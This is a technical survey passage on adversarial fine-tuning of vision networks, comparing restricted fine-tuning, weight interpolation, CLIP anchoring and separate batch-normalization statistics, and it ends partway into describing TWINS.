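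When fine-tuning started from the standard checkpoint, every restricted method stayed below 20% robust accuracy on Caltech-256 with both networks, while full fine-tuning reached 25.91% with ViT and 34.77% with Swin. Some of the restricted runs failed to learn anything. LoRA on Swin, for example, ended at 0.29% clean accuracy, below the roughly 0.4% expected from random guessing. On CIFAR-10, however, LoRA with ViT came within about three points of full fine-tuning's robust accuracy. A low-rank update can therefore sometimes add robustness to a standard network, and poor optimization may partly explain the failures on Caltech-256.

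### Why the checkpoint decides whether restriction helps

A robust checkpoint already has features that survive attacks, so the main risk in fine-tuning is damaging them. Hua and colleagues trained only the head of the robust Swin network on clean Caltech-256 images, and it scored 47.10% under PGD. Training the head on attacked images raised this only to 54.47%, so most of the robustness came from the checkpoint.

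Full fine-tuning can damage these features because it starts with a random head. Gradients reach the backbone through the head, so at first they carry little information about the task but still move the backbone's weights. Freezing the backbone prevents this.

Hua and colleagues also tried freezing the backbone only temporarily. They trained the head adversarially on the frozen backbone, then fine-tuned the whole network. Over five datasets with Swin, this raised the average clean accuracy of full fine-tuning from 76.28% to 84.01% and robust accuracy from 40.04% to 46.25%. It beat every restricted method on average, including those that started with the same trained head. Much of the improvement came from Stanford Dogs, but clean accuracy also rose by about 3 points on average across the other four datasets.

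Updating all the weights is therefore not harmful in itself, provided that the head already works reasonably well when full fine-tuning starts. The best learning rate for full fine-tuning was also five to ten times lower with a trained head than with a random one, which probably kept the backbone closer to the checkpoint.

By contrast, a standard checkpoint's features must change before the network can resist attacks. New biases can shift or suppress these features but cannot change which image patterns they respond to. This is like the steep case in the one-weight example.

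A frozen backbone, even a robust one, cannot gain much resistance to attacks stronger than those in its pretraining. On Stanford Dogs, training only the head of a Swin model gave 73.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, the budget used in pretraining, while adapters gave 68.5%. At 8/255, adapters did better, with 36.3% against 30.9% for head-only training.

Comparing head-only training with full fine-tuning on clean images can help predict whether freezing will work. Hua and colleagues made this comparison across 51 models. The better head-only training did on clean images relative to full fine-tuning, the better it did under attack after adversarial training (a correlation of 0.896). A practitioner with a robust checkpoint could therefore run the clean comparison first, since it takes much less compute.

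### Choosing which weights to free

Which weights are trained matters more than how many. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, started from standard checkpoints and ran one epoch of adversarial training to measure the average size of each weight's gradient. They then froze everything except the 5% of weights with the largest gradients in the network's main matrices, and fine-tuned those at 8/255.

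On CIFAR-10 with ViT-B, the sparse method reached 82.55% clean accuracy and 44.41% under PGD. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights gave 52.32% and 11.92%, and choosing them by their gradients on clean images gave 54.33% and 25.36%. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the sparse method scored 14.34% under AutoAttack, while LoRA scored 4.89% with more trainable weights.

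The sparse method kept robust accuracy close to that of full fine-tuning, but its clean accuracy was lower. Full fine-tuning reached 85.04% on clean CIFAR-10 images, 2.5 points more than the sparse method, and 58.82% on clean TinyImageNet images, compared with 54.40% for the sparse method. The sparse method's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 81.51% when Wang, Ding and Wang trained 1% of the weights to 82.66% when they trained 7%.

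Clean accuracy was lower than without any anchor, even though more than 90% of the weights stayed exactly at their pretrained values. This is hard to reconcile with the view that drift causes the loss of clean accuracy. It probably happened because accuracy on a new task depends on adapting as well as retaining old features, and frozen weights cannot adapt. The gap disappeared when the training loss had a separate term for clean images. With TRADES, which has such a term, the sparse method reached 87.00% clean accuracy and full fine-tuning 86.24%, with about the same robust accuracy.

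Freezing also saves little training time, because most of that time is spent generating attacks. Zhao and Bagchi needed 13.50 hours to fine-tune all of Swin adversarially on Caltech-256 and 11.98 hours to train only the head.

### Interpolating back towards the checkpoint

Write $\theta^0$ for the checkpoint's weights and $\theta^1$ for the fine-tuned ones. Interpolation builds a new network with the weights

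$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta^0 + t\,\theta^1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

Interpolation gives the checkpoint at t = 0 and the fine-tuned network at t = 1. The interpolated weights form a single network that takes no more compute to run than either of them. Trying another value of t requires no more training, whereas a distance penalty requires a new training run for each strength.

The drawback is that interpolation shrinks every weight's movement by the same fraction, however important that movement was for robustness. A two-weight network can combine the steep and flat cases of the one-weight example (curvatures 10 and 0.1). Without an anchor, both weights end at 1 and the total clean loss is 1. A penalty of strength 0.25 moves them to 0.98 and 0.29, which lowers the clean loss to 0.52 and raises the adversarial loss by 0.03. To reach the same clean loss, interpolation has to move both weights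 to 0.72, which raises the adversarial loss by 0.40, about 14 times as much.

Interpolation also needs both networks to perform the same task. A checkpoint with an ImageNet head has no classifier for 200 bird species, so there is no complete network at t = 0. CLIP avoids this problem because its classifier is built from the class names and is the same at both ends.

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) used weight interpolation on CLIP to preserve accuracy on unusual but natural images, such as sketches. On five test sets derived from ImageNet, the interpolated models had higher average accuracy than either the original or the fine-tuned model, and accuracy on ImageNet itself stayed the same or improved. None of these tests included an attacker searching for inputs that the interpolated model gets wrong.

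### Averaging robust and clean models

Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually fails. One network's tenth filter might detect edges while the other's detects a colour, and their average would detect neither well. *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts* (Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by fine-tuning every network from the same robust checkpoint. Short fine-tuning changes the weights too little to change their roles, so corresponding weights can still be averaged.

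They took a ViT-B/16 that was robust on ImageNet at 4/255 and fine-tuned it on clean ImageNet images for between a third of an epoch and three epochs. They then interpolated between the weights of the robust network and the fine-tuned one. Clean and robust accuracy changed smoothly between the two, so a user can choose a balance after training, though moving towards the fine-tuned network still reduces robustness. Longer fine-tuning generally produced better mixtures.

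In a separate experiment, Croce and colleagues mixed four versions of the robust ViT, one of which they had fine-tuned on clean images for 100 epochs. They searched for the mixture with the best average accuracy on ImageNet and seven variants of it. The best mixture used similar proportions of the original robust network and the one fine-tuned on clean images. It reached 82.49% on ImageNet, compared with 76.88% for the robust network alone and 82.64% for a separately trained standard network. The mixture recovered almost all of the lost clean accuracy, but the experiment didn't include attacks, so it does not show how much adversarial robustness was left.

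Croce and colleagues say that short fine-tuning works poorly from a standard base, but give no figures. The reason is probably the same as for freezing. A robust network can regain clean accuracy with small changes to its existing features, but a standard network must replace features that an attacker can manipulate. Longer adversarial training might replace them, but it would also move the weights farther and make the two endpoints of the interpolation less likely to match.

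If the networks use batch normalization, the user normally has to re-estimate the running statistics from training images after interpolating the weights, because the statistics of the two original networks do not match the activations in the interpolated network.

### CLIP-style models

CLIP-style models have a zero-shot accuracy, with only the class names to go on, and a downstream accuracy after training on a dataset, usually with a new head.

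In *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, Mao and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned CLIP adversarially on one dataset and tested its zero-shot robustness on others. They found that full fine-tuning worked better than prompt tuning when training matched the attacked images to text.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the drawbacks of both approaches in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*. They trained CLIP on TinyImageNet at 1/255 and tested it on that dataset and 15 others. The table gives average percentages over all 16 datasets.

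| Version of CLIP | Clean | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.98 | 17.38 |
| Fine-tuned on clean images | 54.76 | 13.79 |
| Adversarially fine-tuned, no anchor | 46.99 | 26.96 |
| Frozen, with adversarially trained prompts | 28.50 | 18.27 |
| Adversarially fine-tuned, output anchor | 58.28 | 28.44 |
| Output anchor and a consistency term | 55.72 | 32.04 |

The frozen version did worst on clean images. Its weights stayed fixed, but the trained prompts changed the signals passing through them, and the model lost more than half of its original clean accuracy. Freezing the weights therefore does not guarantee that the network keeps its abilities. Because the weights are frozen, removing the prompts restores the original model, but it also removes the added robustness.

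The output anchor worked much better. It penalizes the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models' predictions on the same attacked images. On its own, it recovered 11.3 of the 13 points of clean accuracy that unanchored training had lost, and slightly raised robust accuracy. Adding the consistency term, which makes predictions on clean and attacked images agree, raised robust accuracy further but lost some of the recovered clean accuracy.

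The choice of distance mattered a great deal. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues replaced the output anchor with an ℓ2 penalty on features and kept the consistency term, clean accuracy fell to 38.32%, lower than with no anchor. These distances have different scales, so the penalty's strength may explain some of the difference. Anchoring features worked better in *Robust CLIP* (2024), which trains the model to give attacked images the features that the original CLIP gives their clean versions. It kept much more zero-shot clean accuracy than Mao and colleagues' method. A penalty on features also helped in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, mainly by improving clean accuracy, while the penalty on outputs mainly improved robustness.

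Wang, Zhang and colleagues also compared their method with weight interpolation, which had lower clean and robust accuracy, but they plotted only one interpolated model. A fair comparison would trace the whole curve from t = 0 to t = 1, because the main advantage of interpolation is being able to choose any point on it.

In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' zero-shot test, the original CLIP classified 84.76% of clean Caltech-256 images correctly. After Ngnawé and colleagues gave a CLIP model a new head and fine-tuned it adversarially on the same dataset at 4/255, it reached only 31.91%. The models and budgets differ, but the gap is large, and replacing CLIP's text-based classifier with a random head probably discards much of what made the checkpoint useful.

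Restricting the weights did not solve this in Hua and colleagues' experiments. From a CLIP checkpoint on Caltech-256, full fine-tuning at 8/255 reached 37.16% clean accuracy, and the restricted methods did worse, with LoRA at 4.86%. Two later methods still apply LoRA to CLIP with only a few training images per class. *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports much better robustness to PGD than LoRA trained on clean images, and *DAC-LoRA* (2025) varies the strength of the attacks during training. A comparison with clean LoRA shows the benefit of adversarial training, but isolating the effect of the low-rank restriction would require a comparison with full adversarial fine-tuning on the same few images.

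## Separate normalization statistics for clean and adversarial images

Dual-statistics schemes modify batch normalization rather than the weights, keeping separate running statistics for clean and adversarial images. Researchers have tested them mostly on networks trained from scratch, so the results are direct evidence on whether clean and adversarial images need different statistics, but only indirect evidence on whether a pretrained checkpoint's statistics are worth keeping.

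### Why one set of statistics might not be enough

Suppose that a channel's outputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean images, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 on attacked ones. A batch with equal numbers of each has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_a^2}{2} + \frac{(\mu_c-\mu_a)^2}{4} = \frac{1+4}{2}+\frac{1}{4} = 2.75$$

where c stands for clean and a for attacked. The standard deviation is about 1.66. After normalization, the clean outputs have a mean of −0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.60, and the attacked ones 0.30 and 1.21. The next layer therefore receives the two kinds of image on different scales. Plain adversarial fine-tuning uses statistics from attacked images only, which would give the clean outputs a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

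There is some evidence that attacks shift these statistics in real networks. Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, attacked standard networks and then replaced the stored running statistics with statistics from the test batch. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to about 5/255, this raised a small ResNet's accuracy under PGD from 23.1% to 46.6%, though clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.2%. The weights didn't change, so mismatched statistics seem to account for part of the accuracy loss under attack. Using test-batch statistics isn't a practical defence, because each prediction then depends on the other images in the batch, and an attacker who controlled the whole batch could probably exploit that.

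### Mixed training on ImageNet

Xie and Yuille (2019) make the best-known case for separate statistics in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*. They trained ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50, on ImageNet with a budget of 16/255, twice the usual one. Their attacks were targeted, so each had to make the network predict a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing just any error. They tested the trained networks with 2,000 steps of PGD.

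A network trained on clean and attacked images together, with equal weight on each, reached 20.9% robust accuracy. Removing the clean images raised this to 39.2%, which is odd because they were correctly labelled examples of the same classes. The mixed network's accuracy also kept falling as the attack took more steps, while the accuracy of the network trained only on attacked images levelled off.

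Xie and Yuille explained this with a two-domain hypothesis, which holds that clean and adversarial images come from different distributions and that batch normalization cannot estimate useful statistics for a mixture of the two. To test it, they used mixture batch normalization, which gives each normalization layer separate running statistics and affine parameters for clean and adversarial images. The two kinds of images go through the network in separate batches, but all other weights are shared.

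With the adversarial set of normalization statistics, the network reached 38.3% robust accuracy, nearly matching a network trained only on attacked images. With the clean set, it reached about 79% clean accuracy, matching a network trained only on clean images (78.9%). The shared convolutional weights could therefore support either kind of accuracy.

However, they could not support both at once. With the adversarial statistics, clean accuracy was 64.4%, only 2.1 points above that of the network trained on attacked images alone. Someone who always needs protection from attacks would have to use these statistics, and so would gain little clean accuracy from the scheme.

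Xie and Yuille also found that, even within a single set, the batch statistics can still differ from the running statistics at the end of adversarial training, mainly in their variances. Using the running statistics for the last ten epochs of training raised the robust accuracy of the network trained on attacked images by 3.0 points. Fixed statistics are therefore not harmful in themselves, at least late in training.

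### Refitting only the normalization layers

To find out how much of the loss in clean accuracy comes from the normalization layers, Xie and Yuille then took the network trained only on attacked images and fine-tuned its batch-normalization layers on clean images for a few epochs. Clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 73%, which closed almost two-thirds of the gap to the standard network. The network evidently still had most of the features needed for clean images, but its normalization layers used them poorly.

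In the reverse experiment, fine-tuning the normalization layers of a standard network on attacked images gave 0% robust accuracy. This agrees with the results from frozen standard checkpoints.

The test doesn't isolate the normalization statistics, because "fine-tuning" the layers probably changed their affine parameters too. It therefore doesn't show that the convolutional weights determine robustness and the statistics determine clean accuracy. The refitted network may also have lost its robustness, in which case the 73% is not a pure improvement.

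Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022), in *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, separated the two kinds of parameter the other way around. They took a standard ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 and adapted only parts of its normalization layers to attacks of 8/255. The table gives accuracy in percent, with AutoAttack run on 1,000 test images.

| What they adapted | Clean | Under AutoAttack |
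|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.89 | 0.2 |
| Running statistics only | 93.67 | 0.4 |
| Affine parameters only | 22.89 | 14.7 |
| Both | 70.33 | 29.5 |
| Whole network, trained adversarially | 82.33 | 41.6 |

New statistics alone gave almost no robustness and lowered clean accuracy by only about two points, so using statistics from attacked images on clean images did little harm on this network. New affine parameters alone gave some robustness but severely reduced clean accuracy, because the stored statistics no longer matched the signals reaching each layer.

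Adapting both gave 29.5% robust accuracy, although the affine parameters made up only 0.15% of the network's parameters. Xie and Yuille's 0% result therefore doesn't hold in general. Their task was harder, with 1,000 classes and twice the perturbation budget. Walter and colleagues suggest that the network gained robustness by turning off some of its fragile channels. A layer multiplies each channel by $\gamma/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\eta}$, so training can turn off a channel by shrinking its scale γ. This also discards information, which may be why clean accuracy fell so far.

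### Choosing a set at test time

Mixture batch normalization requires knowing whether an image has been attacked before classifying it. In practice nobody knows, because an attacker won't label the images, and choosing the wrong normalization set lowers accuracy. In CIFAR-10 experiments at 8/255 in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the clean normalization set gave 94.91% accuracy on clean images and 0.10% under AutoAttack, while the adversarial set gave 82.77% and 46.19%.

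Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) introduced one solution, *AdvProp*, in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*. It gives up on robustness and uses attacked images only as extra training data. During training, these images pass through an auxiliary set of normalization layers, which the user discards afterwards. ResNet-50's baseline clean accuracy on ImageNet was 76.7%. With attacks of 4/255, mixed training with shared normalization lowered it by 3.2 points, while AdvProp raised it by 0.4. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) repeated the experiment and found a gain of 0.8 points.

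AdvProp is good evidence that adversarial training doesn't have to make shared weights worse for clean images. The need for a second set of normalization statistics seems to depend on the network's size. In the EfficientNet family of convolutional networks, AdvProp beat shared normalization by 0.9 points on the smallest model but by only 0.1 on one of the largest, EfficientNet-B7. Xie and colleagues suggest that a larger network can learn a common representation for both kinds of image without separate statistics.

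For users who do need robustness, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, tried blending the two sets. They ran each image through the network twice, once with each set, and averaged the output scores:

$$z = (1-w)\,z_{\text{clean}} + w\,z_{\text{adv}}$$

With ResNet-26 on ImageNet, w = 0 gave 69.71% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at 8/255 under one of AutoAttack's gradient attacks. Raising w to 0.9 lowered clean accuracy by 12.6 points, to 57.08%, and raised robust accuracy to 6.27%. Every prediction also takes twice the computation. Blending inside the normalization layers gave a worse trade-off than blending the final scores.

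Blending had looked more promising in *Does Data Augmentation Benefit from Split BatchNorms?* (Merchant, Zoph and Cubuk, 2020), which used a second set of normalization statistics for heavily distorted training images. A simple average improved accuracy on both clean and corrupted ImageNet images. But an attacker, unlike blur or noise, can adapt to the defence by searching for a perturbation that fools the network even with the average, and the network is very easy to fool when it uses the clean set.

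Liu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Defending Multiple Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization*, added a small subnetwork to each normalization layer to predict the type of image and weight the sets of normalization statistics accordingly. They designed it for networks that face several types of attack, with one set for each type and one for clean images. They reported gains of 10 to 20 points over earlier defences against multiple attacks. However, the subnetwork is also a neural network, so an attacker can try to fool it too.

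*Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal, 2022) avoided running the network twice by interpolating the few parameters that differ between its clean and robust modes. It used ViT-B/16, which has no batch normalization, and gave it two versions of the classification token, a trainable input vector. The 768 extra numbers were enough to switch the network between the two modes. At the best training setting, the clean mode reached 83.76% on ImageNet and the robust mode reached 52.19% under PGD at 4/255.

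Intermediate vectors gave a smooth range of compromises between clean and adversarial accuracy in a single pass. Averaging the final scores of the two modes gave a slightly better trade-off but took twice the compute. With either method, a user still has to decide how much clean accuracy to give up.

### Is mixing really the problem?

Xie and Yuille reported an exception to their hypothesis. Mixed training with ordinary batch normalization stayed robust to strong attacks when they reduced the budget from 16/255 to 8/255. They cited similar findings on small datasets such as CIFAR-10, and explained that smaller perturbations and simpler images narrow the gap between the clean and adversarial distributions. If so, separate statistics would matter much less for adversarial fine-tuning, which usually has a budget of 8/255 or below.

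Later tests suggest that the problem remained. In Zhang and colleagues' 2024 experiments on CIFAR-10, a network given mixed training with ordinary batch normalization at 8/255 scored 49.75% under ten-step PGD but only 7.03% under AutoAttack. Rebuffi and colleagues found that a similarly trained ResNet-50 lost almost all of its robustness on ImageNet at just 4/255. Their attacks were untargeted, so any wrong label counted as a success. Xie and Yuille's targeted attacks may have been too weak to expose the failure.

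This supports the claim that mixed training can fail at ordinary budgets, but it makes the explanation less convincing. A smaller budget should reduce the gap between the clean and adversarial distributions, yet the failure can still be almost complete.

Group normalization raises a similar difficulty. It computes a mean and variance for each group of channels in each image, so clean images cannot affect the statistics of attacked ones. When Xie and Yuille used it in place of batch normalization, mixed training reached 39.0% robust accuracy and 67.5% clean accuracy. Both were higher than with their adversarial set of batch normalization statistics, and there was no need to choose between sets at test time.

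With untargeted attacks, however, Rebuffi and colleagues found that neither group nor layer normalization prevented the collapse. Robust accuracy was unstable during training and ended close to zero. They attribute the disagreement to the strength of the attacks. If they are right, clean and adversarial images can interfere with each other even when they never share statistics.

Wang and colleagues went further and removed normalization. Their method, NoFrost ("normalizer-free robust training"), uses a type of ResNet that standardizes each layer's weights instead of the signals passing through it. They trained it on equal amounts of clean and adversarial data at 8/255. With ResNet-26, it reached 70.13% clean accuracy and 6.34% robust accuracy under the same attack as in the blending test. The blended network's clean accuracy was 13 points lower at about the same robustness.

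With ResNet-50, clean accuracy was 74.06%, compared with 76.06% for standard training and 59.28% for mixed training with batch normalization. Robust accuracy under PGD is 23.56% in the abstract of Wang and colleagues' paper but 22.45% in the results tables. Under a fast version of AutoAttack that uses only its two gradient attacks, robust accuracy was 9.36%, compared with 6.23% for mixed training with batch normalization.

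The drop from 22.45% to 9.36% shows that PGD overestimated this network's robustness. A momentum-based version of PGD was an even weaker attack, leaving accuracy at 36.11%, which may mean that the network's gradients are unusually hard to follow. Rebuffi and colleagues also say that removing batch normalization this way hurts robustness to stronger attacks. Clean accuracy improves greatly, but robustness improves much less than the PGD figures suggest.

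NoFrost's success also doesn't prove that mixed statistics caused the low clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues tried instance normalization, which can't mix clean and attacked images either, because it computes statistics separately for each channel of each image. With ResNet-26, it raised clean accuracy only from 52.65% to 56.78%, while NoFrost reached 70.13%. Instance normalization may have its own weaknesses on ImageNet, but most of NoFrost's advantage probably comes from something other than avoiding mixed statistics.

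NoFrost is also difficult to use for fine-tuning, because simply deleting the batch normalization layers from a checkpoint trained with them breaks it. The method would need a checkpoint pretrained without normalization, which would have no running statistics to preserve.

### Statistics or affine parameters?

Mixture batch normalization gives clean and adversarial images separate affine parameters as well as separate statistics, so Xie and Yuille's experiments cannot show which of the two matters. *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) divides the design into three choices: which images supply the batch statistics in training, which supply the statistics stored for testing, and whether each kind of image has its own affine parameters.

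Rebuffi and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on clean and attacked ImageNet images with shared normalization statistics but separate scales and shifts. The model reached over 34% robust accuracy, matching a model with fully separate normalization layers. Separate scales and shifts also prevented the collapse in models that used group normalization or layer normalization.

Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with equal weight on clean and attacked images, separating the normalization statistics, the affine parameters, or both. The table gives clean accuracy first, then accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent.

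| What is separate | Set in use at test time | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Shared | 88.06 / 7.03 | 93.70 / 0.48 |
| Both | Adversarial | 82.77 / 46.19 | 61.84 / 23.14 |
| Both | Clean | 94.91 / 0.10 | 94.18 / 0.00 |
| Affine parameters | Adversarial | 81.86 / 44.63 | 60.02 / 23.43 |
| Affine parameters | Clean | 94.74 / 0.04 | 94.30 / 0.00 |
| Statistics | Adversarial | 85.49 / 42.96 | 55.91 / 10.64 |
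| Statistics | Clean | 89.22 / 42.95 | 86.35 / 0.00 |

Separate affine parameters reproduced nearly the whole effect of the full scheme at perturbation budgets of 8/255 and 16/255. Separate statistics did so only at 8/255. At 16/255, robust accuracy with separate statistics was less than half that of the full scheme.

The algebra of the layer helps to explain this. At test time the statistics are fixed numbers, so the layer just multiplies each channel by one constant and adds another:

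$$z = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\,x + \Big(b - \frac{\gamma\mu}{\sigma}\Big)$$

If we ignore the tiny constant η, changing μ and σ has the same effect as a suitable change to γ and b. Separate affine parameters can therefore reproduce the effect of any pair of separate statistics. The reverse is not true in practice, because the data determine the statistics, whereas training can set the affine parameters to whatever lowers the loss.

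The statistics-only results at 8/255 deserve more attention than they have had, because they are the most encouraging results here for an anchor that works through statistics alone. With the clean statistics, the network reached 89.22% clean accuracy and 42.95% under AutoAttack. Compared with the adversarial set of the full scheme, clean accuracy was 6.5 points higher and robust accuracy was 3.2 points lower. The clean statistics were also at least as good as the adversarial ones on clean images and about equal under attack, so there was no trade-off in choosing between them at test time. However, these results come from one network on one small dataset, and the advantage was gone at 16/255.

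Zhang and colleagues also found a flaw in the main evidence for two domains. Xie and Yuille had plotted the running statistics of the clean and adversarial sets, which looked very different. But each set had its own affine parameters, which change the signals that reach later layers. When Zhang and colleagues measured both kinds of image with the same affine parameters, the difference almost vanished. In a standard network, random noise of size 16/255 shifted the statistics about as much as an attack of the same size. Accuracy was 86.6% under the noise and zero under the attack, so a shift in the statistics can't be the main reason attacks succeed.

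They instead propose a two-task hypothesis, which holds that accuracy on clean images and robustness are different tasks, and that a network trained for both needs some parameters specific to each. Those parameters don't have to be in the normalization layers. With shared normalization and two output layers, one for each kind of image, the adversarial output layer reached 16.50% accuracy under AutoAttack at 16/255, compared with 0.48% for a fully shared network. This is still well below the accuracy with separate affine parameters.

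Zhang and colleagues got better results by keeping everything shared and adding a KL term, similar to the one in TRADES, to make the two tasks agree. Robust accuracy at 16/255 was about the same as with separate normalization layers, but clean accuracy was 68.86%, 7 points higher than with the adversarial set of those layers.

Data augmentation studies give mixed support to the view that affine parameters matter more than means and variances. In Merchant and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed at 96.1% with separate means and variances but reached 96.3% with fully separate normalization layers. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022), which separates simple augmentations from complex ones, reports that separating either the statistics or the affine parameters works, and that separating both works best.

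The statistics still have to match the rest of the network. Zhang and colleagues swapped the running statistics of the clean set into a trained network that kept its adversarial affine parameters. At 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 46.19% to 9.16%. When they re-estimated the statistics on clean images with the adversarial affine parameters in place, accuracy was 46.55%. The source of the images therefore made almost no difference, but using statistics measured under other affine parameters removed most of the network's robustness. A method that keeps pretraining statistics, as TWINS does, has to let the weights adapt to them during training, because inserting them into a finished network would probably fail in the same way.

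## Keeping the pretraining statistics during adversarial fine-tuning

Mixture batch normalization keeps one set of statistics for clean images and another for attacked ones. Fine-tuning can instead keep one set from the pretraining data and another from the downstream data, and both may come from attacked images. For example, a robust checkpoint stores statistics from attacked ImageNet photographs, which adversarial fine-tuning normally replaces with statistics from attacked pictures of birds or dogs. Keeping the old set is an attempt to preserve some of what the checkpoint learned.

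Ordinary fine-tuning soon overwrites the pretraining statistics. *Stochastic Normalization* (Kou, You et al., 2020) points out that these statistics do not affect the result unless a method normalizes with them during training.

### Freezing part of a robust network

In *CARTL*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) tested frozen statistics without attacks during fine-tuning. They took a robust checkpoint, froze its early blocks as a feature extractor, and trained the last k blocks on clean images from the new task. This takes much less compute than adversarial fine-tuning, but the loss has no term for robustness, so the network can only keep the robustness it already had. They pretrained Wide-ResNets (ResNets with more channels per layer) on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 against attacks of 8/255, and tested them with 100 steps of PGD at the same budget.

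Fine-tuning more blocks kept raising clean accuracy. Robust accuracy also rose at first, because a new head on a frozen extractor misclassified many images even without an attack. It then fell quickly and ended near zero. Shafahi and colleagues had seen a similar sudden drop when they retrained more and more blocks of a robust network on clean images from its original dataset, so the drop doesn't require a change of task.

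Chen and colleagues then fixed k and varied the batch normalization layers. In every run, they froze the extractor's weights and affine parameters, but its running statistics either kept updating on the new images or stayed at their pretraining values. In the trained blocks, they either trained the affine parameters or froze them. The table gives clean accuracy first, then robust accuracy, in percent. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and GTSRB contains German traffic signs.

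| Transfer | Neither frozen | Extractor's statistics frozen | Trained blocks' affine parameters frozen | Both frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, k = 8 | 91.17 / 14.36 | 90.86 / 14.89 | 90.70 / 17.41 | 90.84 / 18.54 |
| CIFAR-10 to GTSRB, k = 6 | 93.02 / 30.22 | 89.29 / 32.22 | 92.13 / 32.22 | 88.94 / 34.53 |
| CIFAR-10 to SVHN, k = 6 | 95.29 / 3.88 | 95.24 / 9.22 | 95.16 / 4.90 | 94.86 / 11.52 |
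| CIFAR-10 to SVHN, k = 5 | 93.47 / 4.71 | 92.92 / 12.45 | 93.41 / 5.64 | 92.10 / 14.16 |

On SVHN with k = 6, freezing the extractor's statistics more than doubled robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.05 points. On the traffic signs, it raised robust accuracy by 2 points but lowered clean accuracy by 3.73. Freezing the affine parameters of the trained blocks gave the same gain there and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.89 points. Across all four transfers, freezing those parameters raised robust accuracy by between 0.9 and 3.7 points and never lowered clean accuracy by as much as a point. Chen and colleagues don't explain why freezing the statistics reduced clean accuracy so much more on traffic signs.

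The gain in robustness is easier to explain. When the extractor's weights, statistics and affine parameters are all fixed, it computes exactly the function that adversarial pretraining produced. Updating the statistics changes every channel's scale and offset, and training on clean images does not correct any weakness this introduces.

Liu and colleagues ran a related test on a robust ResNet-50. They fixed the backbone's weights, let its normalization statistics adapt, and trained the head on attacked images. On CIFAR-10, the network reached 79.48% clean accuracy and 12.46% under PGD, compared with 89.77% and 52.24% for plain adversarial fine-tuning. The changed statistics may be partly responsible for the low robustness, but Liu and colleagues did not repeat the test with frozen statistics.

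Freezing the normalization layers does little to preserve robustness when all the other weights are fine-tuned. Shafahi and colleagues froze the batch normalization parameters while fine-tuning the rest of a robust network on clean CIFAR-10 images, and the network still lost nearly all its robustness when the penalty on its features was weak.

The full CARTL method adds two constraints that don't involve the statistics. During pretraining, a penalty makes the extractor produce similar features for a clean image and its attacked version. During fine-tuning, the trainer divides each trained layer's weights by their largest singular value and scales them down further, which limits how much the layer can amplify a small difference. With eight trained blocks on CIFAR-10, the two constraints raised robust accuracy from 18.54% to 29.34% and clean accuracy from 90.82% to 91.30%. The fine-tuning constraint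 alone gave 29.97% robust accuracy. Both gains in robust accuracy are much larger than the gain Chen and colleagues got by freezing normalization layers on the same transfer.

### Why fixed statistics can make training unstable

Chen and colleagues tried freezing the running statistics in the trained blocks too, but found it hard to get the network to converge. *Towards Stabilizing Batch Statistics in Backward Propagation of Batch Normalization* (2020) reports a similar failure when moving averages directly replaced batch statistics during training.

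Batch statistics normally cancel any overall growth in the weights that feed a channel. With fixed statistics, the growth passes on to the next layer. If the weights of ten layers each grew by 20%, the signal would become about six times as large, ignoring shifts and skip connections.

Fixed statistics can still work. Practitioners often freeze batch normalization when they fine-tune object detectors, according to *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, and Xie and Yuille gained robustness by using running statistics for the last ten epochs. The learning rate probably matters, because with smaller steps the weights are less likely to change so much that the statistics no longer fit them. Chen and colleagues used settings similar to those of their pretraining, which started at a learning rate of 0.1, while Liu and colleagues tried nothing above 0.03.

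Another solution is to use fixed statistics for only part of the computation. Kou and colleagues did something close to this in ordinary fine-tuning. For each channel at each training step, their method randomly chooses whether to normalize with the batch statistics or with the running statistics, which start at their pretraining values. Training stays stable because only some channels use the running statistics at any one time.

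The chest X-ray experiments measured how reliably the model ranks images with a disease above images without it (AUC, where 50% is chance). With 5% of the dataset, the method reached an average AUC of 72.50%, compared with 70.37% for ordinary fine-tuning and 70.02% for L2-SP. With 15%, it beat ordinary fine-tuning by only 0.37 points. The running statistics keep updating, so the pretraining values fade, and some of the benefit may come from the random switching instead.

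### How TWINS works

TWINS, short for "two-wing normalization", gives the fixed statistics a network of their own. It trains two networks, the Frozen Net and the Adaptive Net, which share their convolutional weights and their head. Both start from the same robust checkpoint. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, each training step goes as follows:

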